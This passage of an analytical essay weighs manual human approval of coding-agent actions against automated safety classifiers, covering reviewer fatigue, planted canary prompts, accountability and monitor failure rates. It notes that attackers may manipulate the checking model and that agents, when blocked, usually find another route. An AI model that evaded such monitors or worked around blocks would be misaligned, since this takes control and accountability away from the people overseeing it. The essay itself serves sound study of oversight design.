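This effort is practical only for rare actions. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled to be irreversible. Delaying only those calls by 30 seconds each would add 4 minutes per 1,000 calls, while delaying every call would add more than 8 hours. However, the harness has to detect dangerous calls, and it might not delay a harmful script that looks routine.

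People can also get used to extra effort, as the weakening effect of the hospital block suggests, though polymorphic designs may slow this habituation. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, so a developer who finds the extra steps tiresome may switch to a mode with no prompts.

### Testing reviewers and giving them rest

A company can plant harmless test prompts that look dangerous and record whether reviewers refuse them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic used planted commands to measure attention but didn't test whether planting them regularly improves it.

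There is a theoretical reason to think test commands would help reviewers refuse more harmful ones. The ideal user in the signal detection example tries to make as many correct decisions as possible. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, this user refuses fewer than 1% of the harmful commands. Adding 20 test commands that are as recognisable as the harmful ones raises that to about 18%, because a worrying command is then more likely to deserve a refusal. The benefit disappears if reviewers learn to tell the tests from real dangers.

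Planted prompts measure one person's attention imprecisely. A reviewer who catches 5 of 10 planted prompts could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. A company would learn more by pooling results across a team than by ranking individuals.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since people also get faster as they learn. Monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may change their behavior just to score well. If an employer measures how long reviewers take to click, a reviewer can wait before approving.

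The evidence that attention recovers with rest more directly supports giving reviewers breaks and rotating them. But a fresh reviewer may know less about what the agent has been doing, and someone who works alone has nobody to take over.

### Supporting the approver or using a classifier

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that developers and employers should support the people who oversee agents. Anthropic argues that prompts require users to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that a classifier makes these routine decisions at least as safely. According to the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

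The proposals overlap. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal includes automated checks and limits on what an agent can do without approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The two proposals differ mainly over who should judge the many ordinary commands in between.

The best objection to relying on a supported approver is that even fresh reviewers miss too much. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so breaks that restored them to that level would still leave them missing most of these commands. Better prompts and training might achieve more, but nobody has shown that they bring people close to the classifier's 89% in a long coding session. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no single measure is enough and recommend combining several. That is plausible, but combining measures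 also takes more of the reviewer's time.

The most serious objection to the classifier comes from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, which argues that even a perfect model can't recover what the user left out of the request. The classifier's mistakes about consent fit this argument. The paper adds that all 21 agent products it examined kept people involved in security decisions. But its survey dates from April 2026, before Anthropic made auto mode the default, and wide adoption doesn't show that a safeguard works.

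The paper also warns that an attacker who can manipulate an agent might manipulate the model that checks it. Keeping the classifier from seeing the agent's explanations and what the agent has read reduces this risk. In an independent test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. In a more informative two-week trial with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

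If the classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way and loses little time, but if it allows a harmful one, the action runs without a prompt and the user may learn of it only from the damage. Repeated blocks return the decision to the user, who may have been doing other work for hours and has to judge an unfamiliar situation. Confinement, checkpoints and a reliable log limit the harm in both cases, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

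Manual approval identifies a person who allowed the action, but blaming someone who had a few seconds to read a raw command doesn't make the next approval safer. With auto mode, no person has approved the particular action. Anthropic warns that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk, but in its two posts on auto mode it doesn't say who is accountable when the classifier wrongly allows something. Many users will also be in auto mode because it is the default, which makes it harder to argue that they knowingly accepted the risk.

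An employer can settle part of this in advance by naming who decides which systems an agent can reach, who reviews its log and who can stop it. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to have the expertise to judge the work, be rewarded for judging it well and gain nothing from approving it. An employer can meet those conditions more easily for a few people who set an agent's limits than for every developer who answers its prompts.
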